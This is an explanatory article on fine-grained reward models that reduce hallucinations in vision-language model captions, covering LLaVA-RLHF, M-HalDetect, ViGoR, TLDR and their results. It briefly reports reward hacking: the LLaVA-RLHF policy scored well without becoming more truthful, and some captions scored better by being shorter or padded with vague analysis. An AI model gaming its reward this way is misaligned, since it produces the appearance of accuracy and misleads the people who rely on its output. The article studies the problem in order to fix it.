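# Fine-grained reward models for visual grounding: how they are trained, how they are checked, and whether they help

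## What is a fine-grained grounding reward, and why not score the whole answer?

A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about medical scans. The output is usually fluent but sometimes wrong. For example, a caption may describe a street café accurately for five sentences and then mention a dog that isn't in the image. A statement that the image contradicts or does not support is called a hallucination.

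One remedy is to train the model further using scores from a reward model, which may be a trained network or a fixed procedure. This training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A whole-answer reward gives the complete output one score, while a fine-grained reward scores parts of the output separately, such as sentences, single claims or image regions.

### How an image becomes text

Much of the early work builds on LLaVA, an open model from 2023. Its image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, and a small projection layer maps those vectors into the space that its language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the user's prompt as one sequence and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and everything written so far.

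Vision-language models get far more training on text than on images. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, point out that LLaVA learned from only 150,000 synthetic image dialogues, while the text-only Flan models had over 100 million examples. Patterns learned from text can therefore override what the image shows. In an example from *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct result is 114. When asked what he wrote, most mainstream models reply 114.

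Ma and colleagues built a test from 4,500 images of unusual but possible scenes. They asked models each multiple-choice question first without the image and then with it. When the first answer was wrong, GPT-5.5 repeated it 26% of the time after seeing the image, Gemini 3 Flash 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%. GPT-5.5 answered 70% of these questions correctly with the image, so nearly all its remaining mistakes were repeats of its first answer. The scenes are meant to defy expectation, and the rates do not carry over to ordinary photographs. Ma and colleagues conclude that scale does not solve the problem, although the overall rate for the InternVL3.5 family falls from 52% at 2 billion parameters to 30% at 38 billion.

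Models may use the image even when their answers contradict it. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) shows that a model can give visual evidence more weight and still follow the text, because its answer also depends on how strong each piece of evidence is. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports that models can answer questions about the relevant visual details correctly and then get the final answer wrong. This is mildly encouraging for training, since some errors lie in what the model writes rather than in what it can perceive.

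### What can be wrong, and what "grounded" means

A claim is the smallest statement about an image that can be true or false by itself, such as "the awning is red". Most caption errors are of the following kinds.

| Error | The caption | The image |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | "A dog lies under the table" | No dog |
| Wrong attribute | "The awning is red" | The awning is green |
| Wrong count | "There are four chairs" | Three chairs |
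| Wrong relation | "The waiter stands behind the woman" | He stands in front of her |
| Wrong location | "The door is on the left of the picture" | The door is on the right |
| Omission | No mention of a queue | A long queue at the door |

Researchers define these categories differently. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset of word-level hallucination labels, classifies the position of a single object under attributes. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) classifies both number and location under objects, and *HalluScope* (2026) separates a wrong absolute count from a wrong comparison of quantities. The "attribute hallucination" rates in two papers may well cover different errors.

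Omission differs from the other errors because the text leaves out a salient fact about the image, so there are no wrong words to mark. Someone has to decide which facts are salient.

Visual grounding also has two senses. In the broad sense, a text is grounded when the image supports what it says. In the narrow sense, grounding links a phrase to the image region it refers to, usually by a box around the object. The usual measure of narrow grounding is intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover together, and runs from 0 to 1. A model can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. For example, it may draw a perfect box around the green awning but call it red, or correctly call it green but box the shop next door. Below, "grounding" means the broad sense unless noted otherwise.

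### From a score to a changed model

People usually build a reward model from comparisons. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a network learns to give each answer a number r that is higher for the preferred answer. The standard assumption, set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

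Scores or comparisons can then change the policy, i.e. the vision-language model in training, in three main ways:

- Rejection sampling draws several outputs, keeps the best-scored one and fine-tunes the policy on it as if it were a model answer.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of better and worse outputs and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, with most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.
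- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, samples a group of outputs to one prompt and compares their rewards. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Sun and colleagues brought this kind of training to images with LLaVA-RLHF (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Annotators compared two answers and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. The team collected 10,000 such preferences for about $3,000. Their reward model has the same architecture as LLaVA, except that its last step outputs a single number for the whole response. They then trained the policy with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm.

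The single score allowed reward hacking. In early runs, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, so the policy could score well without becoming more truthful. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model human-written captions of the image. They also penalised length, because training made answers longer, and longer answers contained more hallucinations. They report a 60% improvement over other models on MMHal-Bench, their own 96-question test, but part of their gains came from human-annotated data added at an earlier stage of training.

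### Two captions of one image

Suppose an image contains twelve facts worth reporting. Caption A makes ten claims, of which nine correctly report nine of those facts and the tenth is the invented dog. Caption B makes three claims, which correctly report three of the facts. Which caption ranks higher depends on the scoring rule.

| Rule | Caption A | Caption B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error is bad | Fail | Pass | B |
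| Number of errors | 1 | 0 | B |
| Share of true claims | 90% | 100% | B |
| Errors plus omissions | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 9 = 9 | A |

Caption B wins under three of the four rules, although most readers who wanted a description would choose A. Computing the share of true claims requires checking every claim, yet this rule still favours B, which says almost nothing. Finer checking does not by itself keep a score from favouring short answers, so the score also has to include coverage.

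Someone must then decide how heavily to weight hallucinations relative to omissions. If a hallucination is penalized λ times as much as an omission, A's penalty is λ + 3 and B's is 9, so A scores better as long as λ is below 6. A newspaper archive and a radiology department might reasonably choose different values of λ.

Experiments show the same pressures. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained captioning models with whole-answer scores from a judge (a general vision-language model prompted to assess another model's output) and with scores built from individual claims. Under the whole-answer scores, hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and missed more facts. When the judge had no reference caption to compare with, the F1 score for object counts, which combines correctness and coverage, fell from 44.1 to 31.1 on a separate captioning benchmark.

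With the claim-based version, penalizing severe errors more heavily reduced hallucinations but increased omissions. Captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts when all errors had equal weight, compared with 1.32 and 0.92 when severe errors had heavier penalties. These counts call for some caution because the same Gemini model was also the judge in training, although human experts who checked about 300 of its labels agreed with 87% of them.

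Sun and colleagues found that whole-answer training made answers longer, but here it made them shorter. The direction depends on what the scorer rewards, and a rising score alone does not show whether captions are getting longer or shorter.

The second problem with one score is credit assignment. In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an output receives that output's advantage, so a false claim gets the same credit as the true claims around it. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) aims to fix this. If A and B form a GRPO group of two, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1, whichever rule produced the scores. If the rule is the share of true claims, A loses, and training makes its nine true claims less likely along with the false claim about the dog. If the rule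 counts omissions, A wins, and training makes the false claim more likely along with the nine true ones.

Whole-answer rewards can still teach a policy not to invent objects. Over many groups, captions with an invented dog should score slightly lower than similar captions without one, and the policy can learn from the difference. But each score also reflects everything else in the caption, so the dog's effect becomes harder to separate out as captions get longer.

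### The precedent in text

The idea of splitting the reward came from work on text alone. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used a dense reward, given after each segment of text, where earlier methods placed one score on the final token. They also trained a separate reward model for each type of error.

Their first experiment varied only how often the model received a reward. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, applying the same toxicity detector either to the complete output or after every sentence. Average worst-case toxicity was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence-level reward.

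The second experiment, on long answers to factual questions, changes reward density and error types together. One reward model checked each sub-sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another checked each sentence for factual errors, and a third scored the whole answer for completeness. In human evaluation, the resulting policy made fewer of the errors covered by the first two models than a policy trained on overall preferences, and its answers were more often judged more complete. Its advantage in overall quality was modest. Annotators preferred it in 30.5% of cases, preferred the other policy in 24.5% and called the rest a tie.

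Wu and colleagues also found that the completeness model picked the right answer of a pair 70.9% of the time, against 57.2% for the overall-preference model. Because both models scored whole answers, this gap supports using narrower questions rather than smaller units of text.

The rewards competed with each other, much as the captions above do. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, average answer length rose from 102 to 179 and the policy copied long stretches of its source passages. Without the factuality reward, answers became short and direct but contained many hallucinations.

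### How fine is fine?

With images, there are more units to choose from than with text alone, because a reward can also apply to part of the picture. The scorer, whether a person, an object detector or a judge model, has a different task for each kind of unit.

| Unit | What the scorer must know |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | How to weigh every error and omission against the rest |
| Sentence | Whether anything in it is false, given the sentences before it |
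| Claim | How to split the text into claims, and whether the image supports each one |
| Span | Which words carry the error, and where they begin and end |
| Token | The same for every piece of a word, with a convention for borderline words |
| Reasoning step | Where a step ends, and whether it reads the image correctly and follows from earlier steps |
| Region | Which object a phrase refers to, and where in the image it is |

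Smaller units locate errors more precisely but are harder to label consistently. Wu and colleagues had two people annotate the same 300 answers. The annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and the team chose its units based on these results. Token-level labels also depend partly on convention. In HalLoc, if an answer invents an object, only the object word is labelled wrong, but if it gets an object's colour wrong, both the colour word and the object word are.

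*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a complete response, from process reward models, which score each reasoning step. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that defining a step is itself a decision. It also describes a general trade-off, in which denser rewards speed up learning but may miss overall quality.

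If a caption leaves out a queue, no sentence, span or token in it corresponds to the omission, so a reward that scores only the words present cannot penalise it. Partly for this reason, Wu and colleagues kept a whole-answer score for completeness. In *ViGoR*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) moved from LLaVA-RLHF's single score to sentence-level scores, but they still asked annotators to list what each description had missed.

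## How are people's sentence-by-sentence judgements and an object detector turned into a reward?

People can usually tell quickly whether a sentence fits a photograph, but they cannot read every caption that a policy produces in training, so researchers have used two substitutes. One is a network trained on a limited set of human judgements to score new captions. The other is an object detector, a vision model that finds objects and draws boxes around them. A detector needs no new labels, but it can check fewer kinds of error.

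ViGoR uses both. An earlier dataset, M-HalDetect, is a simpler place to start because it relies on human labels alone.

### Marking the false parts of a caption

In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) had InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model, describe each of 4,000 photographs four times. They took the photographs from the validation set of COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, because many models train on the rest of COCO and might repeat memorised text.

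Ten annotators, who had each passed a training course with at least 85% accuracy, then marked stretches of the 16,000 descriptions. They chose among four labels, shown here with examples from the street café.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The objects exist, and their descriptions and relations are right | "A woman sits at a table" |
| Inaccurate | An object is absent or wrongly described, or an inference is implausible | "A dog lies under the table" |
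| Analysis | The text interprets the scene, and the image cannot settle it | "The mood is relaxed and friendly" |
| Unsure | The annotator cannot decide (a last resort) | |

By this measure, about 30% of InstructBLIP's text was hallucinated. The annotators could leave a few words unmarked when a sentence had many parts. Unmarked words counted as accurate, so any error the annotators skipped was labelled as correct.

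### From marked text to a scorer

Gunjal and colleagues built their reward model from InstructBLIP itself. They replaced the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a classifier that outputs one of the labels. The model processes the image and the description in one pass, and the classifier labels each sentence at its last token, where the whole sentence and everything before it are available. The model is trained to predict the annotators' labels.

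They trained one version on sentences and another on the shorter segments that the annotators had marked. In the sentence version, they labelled a whole sentence inaccurate if any segment in it was inaccurate or "unsure". This rule is blunt, but they found few sentences that were only partly false. They also tried merging "accurate" and "analysis" into one label. Accuracy on the 800 held-out images was as follows.

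| Unit | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Segment | 83.9% | 77.2% |

The segment version looks more accurate, but it was tested with segment boundaries marked by the annotators. New captions don't have these boundaries, so Gunjal and colleagues could not use this version to score them and treat its accuracy as an upper bound. All their later results come from the sentence version.

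The two-label model had higher measured accuracy but was worse as a reward, because it gave very high scores to analysis. A caption full of remarks about mood could outscore one that described objects. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that harmless analysis is easier to recognise than a correct factual description. The problem was smaller with three labels. When they merged the three-label model's "accurate" and "analysis" predictions, it performed about as well as the two-label model, so they lost little by choosing the three-label model.

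### Picking the best caption, or changing the model

The simplest use of such a scorer is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n captions and the user receives the one with the best score. Gunjal and colleagues call this rejection sampling, but they did not fine-tune the model on the selected captions.

Each sentence in a caption is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability that it is free of hallucination, and the caption's score is the average over its sentences. A perfect caption scores 0, and higher scores are worse. If three sentences have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, their scores are 0.05, 0.11 and 1.61, so the caption scores 0.59, mostly because of the third sentence. But because the score is an average, adding safe sentences that tell the reader little can improve it.

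The same labels can also train the model directly. Standard DPO needs pairs of better and worse answers, which M-HalDetect does not contain. Gunjal and colleagues' variant, fine-grained DPO, works on one segment at a time. For each segment it computes

r = log π(segment | everything before it) − log π_ref(segment | everything before it),

where π is the policy and π_ref is the original model. The loss is −log σ(βr) for an accurate segment and −log σ(−βr) for an inaccurate one, with β set to 0.5. Training thus makes accurate segments more likely than they were in the original model and inaccurate ones less likely. It can ignore analysis or treat it as inaccurate.

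People then labelled captions of 50 new COCO images the same way as before. The measure was the share of truthful words, excluding analysis.

| Method | Truthful share |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, unchanged | 71% |
| Best of 16 captions | 82% |
| Best of 64 captions | 87% |
| Worst of 64 captions | 53% |
| Fine-grained DPO, analysis ignored | 83% |
| Fine-grained DPO, analysis penalised | 70% |

Best-of-64 selection reduced the hallucinated share from 29% to 13%, a 55% reduction, and fine-grained DPO reduced it to 17%, a 41% reduction. The 34-point gap between the best and worst of 64 is good evidence that the scorer works, because the same model wrote all these captions and people agreed with the ranking. But best-of-64 selection requires the model to write 64 captions for every answer, while fine-grained DPO needs no extra computation after training.

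Penalising analysis eliminated the gain. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a caption with a sentence of analysis. When training made that sentence less likely, the model kept generating text after it had run out of accurate content. Both runs used the same labels, so the difference came from the choice of which labels to penalise.

The scorer also helped models whose captions were not in its training data. Best-of-16 selection raised the truthful share from 80.5% to 83.4% for LLaVA and from 47.6% to 70.7% for mPLUG-Owl, another open model. Gunjal and colleagues report the mPLUG-Owl change as a 57% reduction in hallucination, although these figures imply 44%.

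The test used only fifty images, and the share of truthful words doesn't measure what a description leaves out. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that some descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise. They suggest training additional reward models for informativeness.

### ViGoR's human labels

ViGoR (Yan et al., ECCV 2024) uses a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters as its policy. Yan and colleagues collected more information about each caption than Gunjal and colleagues had, added an object detector, and fine-tuned the policy on the captions that scored best.

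Yan and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaVA with the detector alone, then asked people to label captions written by the improved model. They chose this order to make the reward model more sensitive to errors. The annotators therefore judged mistakes that remained after fine-tuning with the detector.

Yan and colleagues had planned to use images from ADE20K, a collection of complex indoor and outdoor scenes, but switched to simpler images from COCO after finding that captions of ADE20K images were too demanding for annotators to judge. Fifteen professional annotators then judged 15,440 captions in about three weeks, or roughly 70 each per working day.

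For every sentence with an error, the annotator picked the type from a list:

- an object that is not in the image
- a wrong attribute, with its type
- a wrong relation between objects
- a wrong location
- an unreasonable conjecture about the image

The annotator also judged whether the sentence was creative, meaning it offered a thoughtful and reasonable interpretation. The annotator rated the whole caption's level of detail and listed what was missing. Yan and colleagues have released the captions with the correctness and creativity judgements.

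The reward model starts as a copy of the model that generated the labelled captions. Unlike Gunjal and colleagues' classifier, it outputs its judgement as text. The prompt contains the image, the caption up to and including the sentence being judged, and a question about the accuracy of "the last sentence in the following description of this image", with an instruction to answer with a single number. After training, the model outputs a positive response if it detects no error and otherwise a negative response that identifies the type of error.

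The prompt includes the earlier sentences for context, because "The waiter stands in front of her" can't be checked without knowing who "her" refers to. It limits the question to the last sentence so that an error in an earlier one isn't counted again. Judging each sentence separately takes more computing time, since a five-sentence caption requires five prompts, whereas Gunjal and colleagues' model scores all five sentences in one pass.

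### The detector's part

The second source of reward needs no annotators. Yan and colleagues extracted the nouns from each caption with a standard language toolkit and gave them, with the image, to Grounding DINO. This open-set detector takes words as search terms, so it is not restricted to a fixed list of object types. It returns boxes, each with a confidence score, and the team kept its default threshold of 0.25. A noun received a positive score if the detector found a matching object and a penalty if it did not.

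Older automatic checks were narrower. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* explains that CHAIR matches a caption's words and their synonyms against COCO's 80 object types. CHAIR cannot check for an awning because it is not one of those types, but an open-set detector can at least search for it.

The detector performs grounding in the narrow sense, and the reward uses its success as evidence of grounding in the broad sense. This inference is reasonable for "there is an awning" but fails for "the awning is red", which is why Yan and colleagues say they kept the human labels.

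### From many scores to one training caption

For fine-tuning, Yan and colleagues used 25,574 images from ADE20K without their labels. LLaVA generated five captions for each image, nearly 128,000 in all. The reward model trained on human judgements scored each caption's sentences, the detector scored its nouns, and the team had to combine these scores into a single ranking.

They looked at errors first. If h is a caption's total penalty from the human-trained model and d its total penalty from the detector, the combined penalty has the form

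P = a · h / Var(h) + b · d / Var(d),

where Var is the variance and a and b are weights. The caption with the smallest P wins. Positive scores serve only to break ties.

The scaling keeps one source from dominating the other just because its numbers are larger. If the scaling literally divides by the variance, it overcorrects. Doubling every value of h would quadruple its variance and halve its contribution to P. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the result independent of the units.

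The method then deletes every sentence in the winning caption that contains a noun phrase the reward stage judged absent from the image, and LLaVA trains on the remaining text. In an early version of the paper, Yan and colleagues credit these deletions with a significant improvement in grounding. The full method's gains therefore come partly from editing captions, not only from choosing them.

### One caption, start to finish

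Take the café again. A woman sits at an outdoor table with a waiter in front of her. There are three empty chairs, a green awning and a long queue at the door, and there is no dog. LLaVA writes five captions, and the first of them reads:

"A woman sits at a table outside a café. A waiter stands in front of her. The café has a red awning. A dog lies under the table, next to three empty chairs. She seems relaxed."

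The human-trained reward model checks each sentence of this example separately. It finds no errors in the sentences about the woman and the waiter or in the last sentence. It flags a wrong attribute for the awning and an absent object for the dog, so h = 2. The detector finds the woman, table, café, waiter, awning and chairs, but not the dog, so d = 1.

Suppose the other four captions receive the penalties below, both weights are 1, and the variances are 2 for h and 0.5 for d. Then P = h/2 + 2d. All these numbers are invented.

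| Caption | Faulty sentences (h) | Nouns not found (d) | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5.5 |

The method selects caption 1, although caption 2 has the smaller plain sum. If the two nouns the detector missed in caption 2 were "pavement" and "queue", and both were correct, the method has rejected the only caption without a false sentence.

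Next, the dog's sentence is removed from caption 1, and LLaVA trains on this text:

"A woman sits at a table outside a café. A waiter stands in front of her. The café has a red awning. She seems relaxed."

The deletion step removes the dog, as intended, but also the three chairs, which the same sentence described correctly. It leaves the red awning because it checks only for absent objects. The queue is still missing because the method can remove text but not add it.

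Fine-tuning then treats every remaining word as correct, including "red". The method uses the sentence scores only to choose one caption, so it does not penalise the word "red" itself. Wrong colours can still become rarer over many images, because captions with fewer errors are chosen more often.

### What changed in the model

Fine-tuning took seven hours on eight graphics processors. Yan and colleagues compared four models on 300 COCO images: the original LLaVA, one trained with the detector only, one trained with the human-label reward only, and one trained with both. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, ranked the four models' captions for each image from 1 (best) to 4 on seven criteria. These are the average ranks on four of the criteria and over all seven.

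| Model | Hallucination | Attributes | Relations | Detail | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 3.28 | 3.28 | 3.27 | 3.01 | 3.24 |
| Detector only | 2.26 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| Human labels only | 2.48 | 2.47 | 2.49 | 2.96 | 2.55 |
| Both | 1.97 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

The combined reward ranked best on every criterion, so the two sources seem to complement each other. More surprisingly, the off-the-shelf detector alone had a better average rank (2.24) than the reward based on labels that 15 annotators spent three weeks producing (2.55).

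The annotators labelled captions from a model that the detector had already improved, so the reward model trained on their labels was trained on relatively few of the errors that the detector removes. It may have been poorly prepared for the original LLaVA's captions, so we can't yet conclude that human labels are less useful.

There are also reasons to doubt the ranks. The detector-only model beat the human-label model on attributes and relations, which the detector cannot check. Each model's ranks barely differ between criteria, except for detail, so GPT-4V may have judged each caption as a whole and ranked it similarly on most criteria. Because the ranks are relative, they do not show how many hallucinations each model still produced.

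The exception is detail, on which the human-label model ranked 2.96, hardly better than the original LLaVA at 3.01. The annotators had rated detail and listed missing elements, but the selection rule puts errors first and uses positive scores only to break ties, so a caption gets little credit for covering more of the scene. The detector-only model used the same rule and still ranked 2.06, possibly because of ties. When several captions name no absent object, the rule picks the one with the most confirmed objects, which is likely to be detailed.

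None of the four models was a LLaVA fine-tuned on randomly chosen captions, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rewards and how much from further training on long descriptions.

Yan and colleagues also ran three tests with short answers.

| Test | Original LLaVA | ViGoR |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench (GPT-4 scores the answers) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| POPE (yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present), average F1 | 67.8 | 83.8 |
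| MME (short questions on ten skills), total | 960.1 | 1,309.3 |

ViGoR's training used only requests for descriptions, so gains on direct questions suggest that its effect extended beyond descriptions. Sun and colleagues' LLaVA-RLHF, which rewards whole answers, scored 1.4 on MMHal-Bench when Yan and colleagues counted only its reinforcement learning, not its additional training data.

The POPE gain is large, but LLaVA's accuracy started between 51% and 54%, close to guessing. If half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7, and LLaVA had 67.8. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to answer "no", which is useful but a smaller improvement than learning to identify objects better. POPE also tests whether objects are present in an image, which is exactly what the detector rewards.

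The MME results support the same conclusion. The score for reading text rose most, from 57.5 to 145.0, although neither source of reward targets that skill. The annotators did check colour, but its score rose only from 85.0 to 100.0. A general change in how the model answers short questions would explain this pattern better than improvements in specific visual skills.

All these results are from 2024 and are for the first version of LLaVA at 7 billion parameters. Current models make fewer of the simple mistakes that ViGoR removed, so they should not be expected to improve as much.

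### Where the two sources fall short

A detector works well for things with clear outlines, but Yan and colleagues note that theirs does not handle attributes, layouts or background areas such as sky, grass or road, which vision researchers call "stuff". This gap can cause harm as well as missed errors. If the detector finds no box for "pavement", the reward penalises a correct noun, the sentence containing it may be dropped from the training text, and training steers the policy towards mentioning whatever the detector can find.

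The human labels cover more kinds of error, but they describe the mistakes of one model at one stage of its training. Yan and colleagues warn that a model with very different failures may need new labels, at further cost. Gunjal and colleagues' results support a milder version of this warning. Their scorer learned from InstructBLIP's captions and still helped two other models, cutting hallucination by 15% in LLaVA and 44% in the other. But LLaVA already made far fewer errors, so the test does not show how much unfamiliar mistakes limited the scorer.

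### Detectors and human labels in 2026

Researchers still use detectors as rewards. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work out where a photograph was taken and to explain its reasoning (*Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models*). They wanted the explanation to cite things visible in the picture.

Their grounding reward is the product of two factors. Grounding DINO searches the image for each entity that the explanation names, and the first factor is the average of its highest confidence scores. The second is the number of entities that the explanation shares with a reference explanation, divided by the number of different entities across the two.

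Suppose an explanation names an awning, a street sign and a dog, and the detector's confidence is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The average is 0.53. If the reference names the awning, the sign and a palm tree, the two explanations share two of four entities, an overlap of 0.5. Multiplying the average by the overlap gives a reward of about 0.27. The dog lowers both factors. The missing palm tree lowers only the overlap, so this reward penalises omissions, which a detector alone cannot do, but it requires a reference explanation for every training image.

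ViGoR turned the detector's confidence into a yes-or-no judgement and used it to choose training captions. Yu and colleagues keep the confidence as a number and use it as a reward in GRPO, with the same weight as the reward for judging how much reasoning an image needs. A later training stage rewards only location accuracy. Although the detector scores entities one by one, GRPO receives a single number for the whole explanation.

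When Yu and colleagues removed the grounding reward, the share of correctly named cities on their own test fell from 55.8% to 53.9%, and the share of correct countries fell from 89.2% to 87.8%. On a public benchmark, the share of guesses within 25 kilometres fell from 45.3% to 43.7%. These losses are modest but consistent. The tests measure location accuracy and do not check whether the objects mentioned in the explanations are in the image.

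Yu and colleagues also ran into the detector's limits when preparing their data. They treated reasoning steps with a detector confidence below 0.3 as "implicit" clues, such as an architectural style, and kept those that also fitted similar images. Good geographers rely on such clues, but if an explanation names one as an entity, the grounding reward gives it little credit because there may be no object to put a box around.

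M-HalDetect has since become a test set. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a small reward model that checks each phrase as a caption is written. They trained it on a vision-language model's judgements of its own phrases, without human labels, so the annotators' marks from 2023 were an independent check. The small model reached 72.0% accuracy and an F1 of 81.7 on M-HalDetect, compared with 68.9% and 78.7 for Open-CLIP, the general image-text matching model it is based on.

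A three-point gain is encouraging for a method that needs no annotators, but the figures warrant some caution. Under the usual definitions, the precision, recall and accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report imply that about 82% of the test items are positive for their own model and about 75% for Open-CLIP. The share should be the same for both models if they were tested on the same items with the same labels.

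## Can models label the errors instead of people?

ViGoR's human labels took 15 annotators three weeks, and they describe the mistakes of one early model. Researchers have since found ways to produce such labels by machine. One is to plant errors in correct text, so that the position of every error is known in advance, though these errors may not resemble the mistakes that models really make. Another is to have a model split an answer into claims and check each claim against the image. This method deals with real mistakes, but the checking model can be wrong about them.

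### Planting errors in correct captions

In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a "token-level detective reward" model, which labels every token of an answer as right or wrong. They started from DOCCI, which has long human-written captions for about 15,000 images, and Visual Genome, which has 1.7 million short question-answer pairs for 108,000 images. They used Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to merge the pairs for each Visual Genome image into a caption.

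The same language model then rewrote the captions, adding one or two small errors to each. Fu and colleagues gave it only the text, to keep visual biases out of the edits. They asked for eight types of error, shown here with examples from the street café.

| Type | Correct caption | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | The waiter stands in front of her | The waiter stands behind her |
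| Visual attribute | The awning is green | The awning is red |
| Attribute binding | A green awning and white chairs | A white awning and green chairs |
| Object identity | The waiter holds a tray | The waiter holds a jug |
| Counting | Three empty chairs | Four empty chairs |
| Small object | A tiny bell hangs by the door | A tiny flag hangs by the door |
| Written text | The sign reads "Open" | The sign reads "Closed" |
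| Counterfactual | A woman sits at a table | A woman is not sitting at a table |

The team used a further prompt to check that the two captions differed in meaning and in the requested way, and discarded pairs that failed. Tokens that changed between the two captions are labeled wrong and all others right, so in "The awning is red", only "red" is labeled wrong.

The method produced about 650,000 faulty captions and 1.2 million wrong answers to short questions. M-HalDetect, for comparison, has 16,000 labelled descriptions.

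### One label for every token

Like Gunjal and colleagues, Fu and colleagues replaced the final layer of a vision-language model, but their new layer turns each token's internal vector into a single number, which a logistic function converts into the probability that the token is right. A token counts as wrong if its probability is 0.5 or less. A sentence with any wrong token counts as wrong, and so does an answer with any wrong sentence.

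They built two versions, one on PaliGemma (3 billion parameters) and one on Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion), using eight H100 graphics processors. For comparison, they trained a whole-answer scorer with the same data and architecture but only one label per answer. These are the results on held-out DOCCI captions, with and without planted errors.

| Scorer | Token accuracy | Sentence accuracy | Answer accuracy | Average precision on wrong tokens |
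|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR, PaliGemma | 98.6% | 86.5% | 83.1% | 41.3 |
| Whole-answer scorer, PaliGemma | | | 81.1% | |
| TLDR, Llama 3.2 | 98.9% | 90.8% | 88.2% | 45.7 |
| Whole-answer scorer, Llama 3.2 | | | 86.7% | |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 95.5% | 66.9% | 52.9% | 19.7 |

The token accuracies are misleadingly high because more than 95% of the tokens are correct, so a scorer that never flagged an error would also exceed 95%. GPT-4o's 95.5% is therefore poor, and its answer accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Average precision is more informative because it measures how well the scores rank wrong tokens above correct ones, where 100 is perfect. Even the better TLDR model is far from reliable by this measure.

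The finer labels alone account for a gain of 2.0 points over the whole-answer scorer for PaliGemma and 1.5 for Llama 3.2. This is a small improvement in judging whole answers, but the finer model also shows where the error is.

The results also vary widely by error type, which the average doesn't show. With PaliGemma, TLDR scored higher than the whole-answer scorer on object identity (90.6% to 73.2%), but lower on spatial relations (60.2% to 74.1%) and small objects (75.0% to 79.0%). Fu and colleagues suspect that the lower scores come from the rule that fails an answer if any single token is flagged. Under that rule, if a scorer wrongly flagged one correct token in 200, independently of the others, a correct caption of 100 tokens would pass only 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰).

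But false alarms of this kind should lower accuracy for every error type, since largely the same correct captions can be used to test all of them. Accuracy is lower for only two types, which suggests that TLDR also misses many planted errors of those types.

### Planted errors and real ones

Real errors may differ from planted ones. A model's caption can contain many errors, and later sentences may build on an earlier error, for example by describing the invented dog's fur. Most planted errors swap one detail for another, whereas the model added the dog to the café scene.

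Some planted errors may not be errors at all, because the checks compare only text, without using the image. One example in the paper changes "A soldier" to "A soldier has no sword in hand", which is true of most photographs of soldiers. Other planted errors are odd enough to spot without the image, such as the blue apple in one of the prompts.

Fu and colleagues tried to address this by telling the language model to keep its edits realistic and by having three people check TLDR's labels on 100 samples with captions written by three vision-language models. They report sentence-level "false negative" rates of 8.7%, 10.5% and 9.8%, but do not define the term. In TLDR's notation a wrong token is the negative case, so these rates could refer to correct sentences that it flagged or to wrong sentences that it missed.

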